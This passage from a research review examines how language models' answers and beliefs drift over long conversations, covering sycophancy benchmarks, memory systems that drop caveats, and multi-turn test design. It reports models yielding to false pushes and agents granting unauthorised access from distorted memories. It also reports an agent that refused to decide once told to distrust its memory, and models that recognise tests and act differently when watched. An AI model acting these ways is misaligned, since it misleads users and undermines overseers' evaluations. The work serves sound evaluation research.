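In this model, the effect accumulates only in the user, while the chatbot follows the same rule in every round. A chatbot could therefore contribute to a spiral even if its own answers don't drift. The simulations can't show how often this happens, because real users don't reason perfectly and can get information elsewhere. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies real conversations, which could show whether the user, the chatbot or both change over time.

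### Corrections that readers miss

A chatbot can also disagree with a user without correcting the mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond to factual errors in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether a false statement was true. In others, the error was incidental, as when a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the false statement.

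The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the requests for information. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back said outright that the statement was wrong. The rest used only indirect wording, such as calling it an oversimplification. Of all the replies to these requests, 29.4% combined pushback with praise or agreement, and the agreement usually came first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained pushback.

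The researchers then recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated false statements for accuracy before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably reduced belief. They rated the false statement inaccurate less than 29% of the time after indirect pushback, and still less than half the time after explicit refutation (46.7% for English speakers and 43.8% for German speakers).

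Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that combined agreement with indirect pushback reliably reduced belief. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the four types of reply had only about 25 readers per language, so the difference between languages needs replication.

The models pushed back more often when the researchers started each reply with the words "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This also made some models object to true statements.

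The study used single replies, so it doesn't show whether repeated indirect corrections eventually work. But it shows a problem with scoring chatbots only on whether they disagree. In a long conversation, a chatbot might pass that test at every turn while the user's mistaken belief stays the same.

### What a research agent carries forward

Reading long texts can shift a model's stated answers, so an agent that spends hours on one-sided documents might judge later material differently. The claim that this distorts agents' work in real use is an inference. There is more direct evidence that condensing what an agent has read can remove the basis for its conclusions.

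*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests several kinds of memory that carry information from one session to the next. A running summary kept the conclusion of a calculation but dropped the entries behind it, so a later model couldn't check or correct the result. Mem0, a popular memory product, kept those entries but added an average of 38 numbers per memory that weren't in the original session. A small model wrote these memories, and a stronger one might preserve more.

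### A claim without its warning

Memory software could separate a claim from a warning about it in two ways. It might drop the warning when summarizing, which would resemble forgetting. It might also store the two as separate notes and later retrieve only the claim, which would resemble the dissociation proposed to explain the sleeper effect in people. Nobody seems to have tested the second possibility.

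In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored memories preserve the source of a claim. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source that couldn't speak for the user, such as a third-party report. Seven models condensed the histories into notes, using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory products.

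When the claim came from the weaker source, the notes left it out in 74.0% of cases, kept it with suitable attribution in 8.2%, and gave it more authority than its source justified in 17.8%. About two thirds of the claims they kept had therefore lost the information that should have limited their use. The rate of excess authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5, which left out most of the claims, to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a follow-up, this rate rose to 55.8% when the models had to keep the claim, but fell to 9.9% when they also had to record who had said it and how certain it was.

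These losses affected what agents did later. In 50.3% of cases, agents given a note without its source took an action that the source didn't authorise, about as often as when the user had authorised it. Naming the source in the text reduced this rate only to 40.5%. Adding an explicit label for the claim's authority reduced it to 2.7%, with no loss of legitimate actions.

*Manufactured Confidence* comes closer to a sleeper effect because it involves claims that agents initially discount. In the paper, an agent decides whether to grant a user called Alice access to restricted material. She is only a "viewer", but the agent's memory contains a false claim that she is an administrator. The table shows the percentage of all her requests that the agent wrongly granted.

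| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% repeats because the mix of requests was fixed, so the five figures aren't independent measurements. The differences between the rows are more informative. Tentative wording prevented most or all of the wrongful access, while naming the source usually made little difference.

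Given a casual remark that someone had mentioned Alice's promotion, two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, dropped the tentative wording and stored the promotion as a fact every time. A system that saved the remark word for word never did. These results suggest that a claim can gain influence later without any new argument, because the software has rewritten it.

However, the experiment didn't follow the same claim from rejection to acceptance. The tentative wordings in the table went straight into the prompt, and the remark given to the memory products contained no explicit warning. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a note saying that a claim is false would survive several rounds of summarising, or whether the model would accept the claim if the note disappeared.

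The same problem can arise without an attacker. In some test conversations, Alice had been an administrator but no longer was. When the conversation mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their records, and the agent granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Starting a fresh context doesn't help if the memory software then inserts the outdated fact.

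Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped the wrongful access, but the agent then refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Letting three of the models also check an accurate staff directory worked better, since they then granted no wrongful requests and still approved the legitimate ones.

### Training on documents labelled false

A warning can also lose its effect when developers train a model on the text that contains it. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that they were false. For one large Qwen model, the average rate of belief in such claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% produced by documents without warnings. When the models were instead given the same documents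 in context, they recognised the claims as false.

*LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* reports that the effect also occurred when the documents came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Corrections that named the real winner worked better than plain denials, but the average belief rate was still 39.9%.

An earlier study, *Believe It or Not* (2025), found that disclaimers weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, although models could identify the documents as false when asked. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, an informal follow-up to the 2026 work, found that models mostly ignored a simple denial, but belief fell significantly when the text was attributed to a known fiction writer or when a credible expert called it false.

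Training exposes the model to the claim many more times and changes its weights, so this isn't a sleeper effect, even though a discounted message appears to gain influence. Conversations would carry this risk only if a developer later trained the model on them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that rejects a claim in a conversation states it as a belief after training on the transcript.

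## When in a conversation should a model be tested?

Suppose a user wants a model to say that copper bracelets relieve arthritis. The probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether they do is 2% at the start, 60% after the user's fourth push, 35% after twenty neutral turns and 5% after the user withdraws the claim. A developer who measured only at the start and the end would conclude that the user had barely moved the model, while one who measured only after the fourth push would see a serious failure. Both would miss that the probability is still 35% if the user changes the subject for twenty turns without withdrawing the claim.

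| When the question comes | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, before any push | The default answer and how much it varies | Anything that depends on the conversation |
| Straight after a push | An immediate shift, or hidden accumulation if the test records probabilities | Whether the shift lasts or grows |
| After neutral turns | Influence that remains once the pushes have stopped | Whether it faded, held steady or grew, unless there is an earlier measurement |
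| After a retraction | Influence that survives the withdrawal | Influence that would have lasted if nobody had withdrawn the claim |

The first-turn test predicts later behaviour poorly, but the other three tests are hard to interpret without it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave in to a user more often when their original answer was wrong. A model can therefore look weak under pressure because the test contains many questions it got wrong before the user pushed back.

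### A protocol in eight steps

1. Ask the question in at least 20 fresh contexts, using several wordings. This gives the starting probability and shows how much the answer varies without any influence. Twenty "no" answers in a row are still compatible with a true "yes" rate of up to 14%.
2. Prepare histories of equal length. One contains pushes for a wrong answer and one contains only neutral exchanges. A third contains good evidence for a correct answer, on a question that the model initially gets wrong.
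3. Choose the measurement points in advance, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 turns. Doubling the gap covers a long conversation with few measurements.
4. At each point, copy the conversation, ask the question in the copy and discard it. Record the log-probabilities of both the original answer and the target answer where the developer provides them.
5. In a separate set of conversations, let the model write its own replies and calculate the hazard at each push. Keep running the conversations in which the model gives way, because some models later return to their first answer.
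6. Stop the pushes. Continue some copies with a short neutral stretch, some with a long one and some with a retraction, then ask again.
7. Ask in a fresh context, once with the memory feature on and once with it off. If the answers differ reliably, the stored notes are carrying the influence.
8. Repeat all of this on many topics.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) already use part of the fourth step. They ask the original question after every push but leave the question and answer out of the continuing conversation. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni use another part in PARROT, a test that pairs a neutral version of each question with one in which an authority asserts a wrong answer. They track the log-likelihoods of the correct and asserted answers separately.

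Without log-probabilities, an experimenter has to carry out the fourth step by counting answers, and needs roughly 760 copies of the conversation at each of the two points for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%. With log-probabilities, one reading at each point shows the change. Because the many-shot curves were smooth, a series of early readings might also help predict a later change of answer, though nobody has shown that such forecasts work for arguments.

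The estimated hazard at late pushes can be very uncertain because few conversations may remain in which the model has not given in. If the hazard is 5% at every push, only about 77 of 1,000 conversations will remain after 50 pushes. A report should therefore give the number of remaining conversations beside each hazard.

Small choices about format can also change the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each sycophancy benchmark fixes its own number of turns, its own pushback and whether the user names an answer. It also cites a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when the allowed reply is too short for a model to finish its reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting its own mistakes look like one general tendency to change answers. With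 enough room, the two behaviors become distinct, and self-correction is the larger effect.

### How many conversations, and how long?

Suppose that a model fails in 1% of long conversations, and only after turn 50. A five-turn test has no chance of finding the failure, so a million such tests would also find nothing. If the conversations run well past turn 50, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n of them is

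1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For 300 conversations, that is 95%. The number needed rises quickly as failures become rarer.

| Share of long conversations that fail | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. In the best result from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 with an added checking procedure followed none of 500 wrong hints, and the paper gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. That bound applies only to the kind of test that produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

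Three hundred conversations can provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests if they share scripts. Suppose there are 60 scripts with five runs each, and each script either always causes a failure or never does. Repeated runs then add nothing, and the chance of finding a failure caused by 1% of scripts is only 45%. An imperfect judge also raises the number of conversations needed, from 299 to 373 if it detects four failures in five.

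Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring the failure rate. Three failures in 300 conversations are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. A developer would need about 2,300 long conversations with each version to tell reliably whether an update has raised the rate from 1% to 2%.

Three hundred conversations of 60 turns contain as many turns as 3,600 conversations of five, but they take more computation because the text the model has to read grows with each turn. If the turns are equally long, the model reads about ten times as much in the long conversations, unless the software caches earlier text. Starting from saved 50-turn histories avoids most of this computation, but continuations of the same history are not independent, and a history written by another model may not reproduce the problem.

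### When the answer ought to change

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of resistance but would be of little use. If a user cites a large, well-run trial that the model had not considered, the model's probability of "yes" should rise. A test that counts every change as a failure treats this justified change as giving in.

*FIGS* shows how often a benchmark can mistake a correct update for sycophancy. It took scenarios in which the user was right to correct the model and scored them with the method from SYCON Bench, the five-turn benchmark by Hong and colleagues. The method counted 25 changes of side, of which 14 were correct updates. *FIGS* also repeated SycEval, a benchmark that challenges each answer with a scripted rebuttal. One grading model flagged 93 replies as sycophantic and another flagged 40 of the same set. Nine of those 40 were valid corrections.

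Tan and colleagues measure both kinds of change in DuET-PD, a test of nine models. If a model first answers correctly, the user argues three times for a plausible wrong answer. If it first answers incorrectly, the user argues three times for the right one. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, which asks for the safe option among several. The table, which includes four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, gives the percentage of answers that had changed after the third argument.

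| Model | Knowledge: gave up a correct answer | Knowledge: accepted a correction | Safety: gave up a correct answer | Safety: accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 85.3 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3 | 96.4 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama, told to be cautious | 94.8 | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Llama, trained to resist | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
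| Llama, trained on both | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and kept about half of those correct answers after misleading pushes. Its accuracy after the pushes was 27.32%. This is the paper's best-known figure and is easy to misread. The paper itself at one point wrongly describes it as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer.

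The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one reply over another, for both kinds of training. Resist-only training rewarded rebutting misleading persuasion, while training on both also rewarded accepting correct persuasion. Resist-only training made Llama very hard to mislead and almost impossible to correct. Training on both worked well for safety questions, but on knowledge questions Llama still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers.

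The difference probably comes from what the model knows. In DuET-PD, misleading and correct pushes both assert that a particular option is the correct answer, usually with a supporting appeal. A model can treat them differently only if it knows the answer or recognizes that the argument is flawed. Llama initially answered 72% of the safety questions correctly but only 37% of the knowledge questions.

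The safety result is also limited because the acceptance rates for the trained versions rest on few questions. Training raised the model's initial accuracy so much that it could be corrected on only about 50 safety questions, compared with 132 before. Those that remained were probably the harder ones.

### The price of stubbornness

Which version of Llama is best depends on how often users are right. The next table uses the DuET-PD rates to estimate the number of errors in 100 conversations. Yielding to a wrong push and rejecting a correct one each count as one error.

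| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: half the pushes are wrong | Knowledge: one in ten is wrong | Safety: half the pushes are wrong | Safety: one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | 11 | 61 | 35 |
| Trained to resist | 46 | 78 | 50 | 89 |
| Trained on both | 42 | 17 | 22 | 28 |

On knowledge questions, the original model makes the fewest errors when only one push in ten is wrong, even though it gives up almost every correct answer that a user challenges. Training on both correct and incorrect pushes reduces errors only when more than about 29% of pushes are wrong. *Room to Reconsider* advises benchmark designers to check this break-even point before they call pushback harmful. On safety questions, it may be wrong to weight both kinds of error equally, since one dangerous answer can do more damage than several rejected corrections.

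*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tests whether a model can accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, an ability the paper calls correction selectivity. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items in eight domains and three levels of difficulty. It applies pressure through doubt, an appeal to authority or an explicit wrong suggestion, each in three wordings. Across seven widely used assistants, a model's willingness to change its answers did not guarantee that it changed the right ones. The 600 items come from 272 distinct questions, so the results are less precise than they would be with 600 independent items. For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 600 independent items and about 6 with 272. The paper doesn't propose a training method.

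Reducing one error without increasing the other has proved difficult. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared several training methods and adjustments made while a model is running. Methods that reduced yielding to unsupported pressure often reduced justified updating too, even when the researchers optimised for both. The two behaviours also relied on overlapping parts of the models. How far they can be separated probably depends on the setting, since *Room to Reconsider* found that they were separable when models could reason at length.

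The procedure that kept GPT-5.1 from following any of the 500 wrong hints also made it reject 12% of valid hints. After a rejection, the model solved the problem again from the beginning, so rejecting valid hints mostly added computation and did little harm to accuracy. With four simpler forms of self-correction, the model accepted every valid hint but followed roughly 8% to 11% of the wrong ones.

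### Tests in which the right amount of change is known

In DuET-PD, a push toward the correct answer may contain no evidence beyond the assertion itself, so it isn't clear how much a careful reader should change their mind. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) examines how models' stated beliefs change as evidence arrives over several turns. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) removes more of this ambiguity with BeliefTrack, a benchmark of puzzles in which a program can calculate the correct answer at every turn.

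In one puzzle, the model must work out a hidden rule about groups of three numbers from a fixed list of candidates. If it learns that 1, 2, 3 obeys the rule, "ascending order" remains possible but "sum greater than 10" does not. After each clue, the model lists all the rules that are still possible. In the other puzzle, the model must work out which faults could explain the readings from an electrical circuit.

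The benchmark counts three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay if it changes a correct list after clues that add nothing new. It fails to update if it doesn't produce the right new list after a user corrects an earlier clue. The new list may include a rule the model had ruled out. It fails to isolate if irrelevant text, such as an expert's opinion or an emotional appeal, turns a correct list into a wrong one. The table shows the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent.

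| Puzzle and failure | Original | Instructions to track beliefs | Trained on rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: failed to stay | 47.0 | 49.0 | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Rules: failed to update | 60.0 | 69.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Rules: failed to isolate | 83.7 | 81.4 | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| Circuits: failed to stay | 43.2 | 47.4 | 20.0 | 12.1 |
| Circuits: failed to update | 62.7 | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
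| Circuits: failed to isolate | 95.4 | 81.4 | 34.9 | 16.3 |

These rates may overstate how often a user would see a failure, because a puzzle counts as failed if the model fails in any of three runs. A rate of 47% could come from a model that fails in 19% of single runs, if all the puzzles are equally hard, or from one that always fails on the same 47% of puzzles. Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot study with irrelevant text, where GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7% on 135 examples.

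Xu and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from a score. The score was the number of items in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If the correct list is A and B and the model gives B and C, the score is one third. Across two small Qwen models and both puzzles, the training reduced failures by an average of 70.9%, with little change on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. The models became more resistant to irrelevant text, although the training examples contained none.

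This is better evidence of selective updating than the DuET-PD training, because both failures to stay and failures to update fell. But every clue in these puzzles is labelled as evidence, whereas real users mix evidence with opinions and feelings. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback.

Before training, models more often failed to update their answers when more turns separated a mistaken clue from its correction. A test that corrects the mistake immediately will therefore underestimate how often models fail to update. Models also more often failed to keep their answers as redundant clues accumulated, though part of that increase could come from having more turns in which to make a mistake.

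### What developers report about long conversations

Developers now routinely include multi-turn conversations in their safety tests, and a model that does worse on single-turn tests doesn't always do worse on these. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn tests.

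Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that an average over topics can also hide changes. Compared with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 improved in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. The two models had comparable results on child safety and mental health.

These summaries describe the tests as multi-turn but don't give the number of turns, so readers can't tell how late in a conversation the tests could detect a failure. Even more useful than the number of turns would be the hazard at each turn, which is the probability that a model fails at that turn if it hasn't failed earlier.

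OpenAI has described selecting long conversations because they were likely to cause failures, which finds problems efficiently but doesn't estimate how common they are. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added test sets for mental health and for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, with language models as graders. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra replied more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human testers. The improvement extended to severe cases where the danger came from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

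The version people use may also behave differently from the one researchers test. Outside researchers usually send messages through an API, the interface for developers, which can leave out the public product's instructions and features. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the public product in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and found large differences. Anthropic also found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

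The same 56 conversations also give a reason to measure at every turn. Some had nearly identical total levels of a behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, but very different paths from turn to turn. The study is too small to find rare failures. If the researchers divided the conversations evenly among the two models and two interfaces, each combination would have had 14. A failure that never appeared in those 14 could still occur in 19% of similar conversations.

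### Scripted and simulated users

A script sends every model the same messages, so differences between models or turns can't come from the user. But a scripted user is less realistic, because it may ignore a good rebuttal or object to something the model never wrote. A simulated user, played by another model, can respond to each reply and usually finds more failures, as the adaptive user did in the 25-turn tests by Tang and colleagues.

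That makes a simulated user better for finding failures and a script better for explaining them. An experimenter can use both, first letting the simulated user find conversations in which the model fails, then replaying the user's messages as a script with neutral turns in place of the earlier attempts at persuasion.

Testing with a single script is not enough, however, because its wording can affect the result. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 17 ways of expressing a belief on 16 models. The wordings varied in certainty, tone and claimed evidence, and some persuaded models significantly more consistently than others. The effect of changing the wording from turn to turn can therefore be mistaken for accumulating persuasion. Randomising the order of the messages across conversations would prevent this.

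### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

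Those audits were not specifically tests of long conversations, and the percentage doesn't show whether suspicion made the model safer or by how much. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some harmful behaviour may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

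Long tests could make the problem worse, because the model's suspicion that it is being tested may also accumulate. Few real users would repeat nearly the same sentence for 40 turns, chat about gardening and then ask a multiple-choice question. If suspicion makes the model harder to persuade, the hazard will fall at later pushes for a reason that wouldn't apply in ordinary use. The neutral conversation can't fully correct for this, because it looks less like a test than the conversation with pushes.

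Experimenters can reduce the problem by basing scripts on real conversations, with users' permission, and by phrasing the final question as a user would. At each measurement point, they can also copy the conversation, ask the model in the copy whether it looks like a test, and then discard the copy. The model's answer may be incomplete, so researchers with access to its internal activity should check that activity too. If the hazard and the signs of suspicion change at the same turn, experimenters should repeat the test with a more natural script before concluding that the model has become more resistant.
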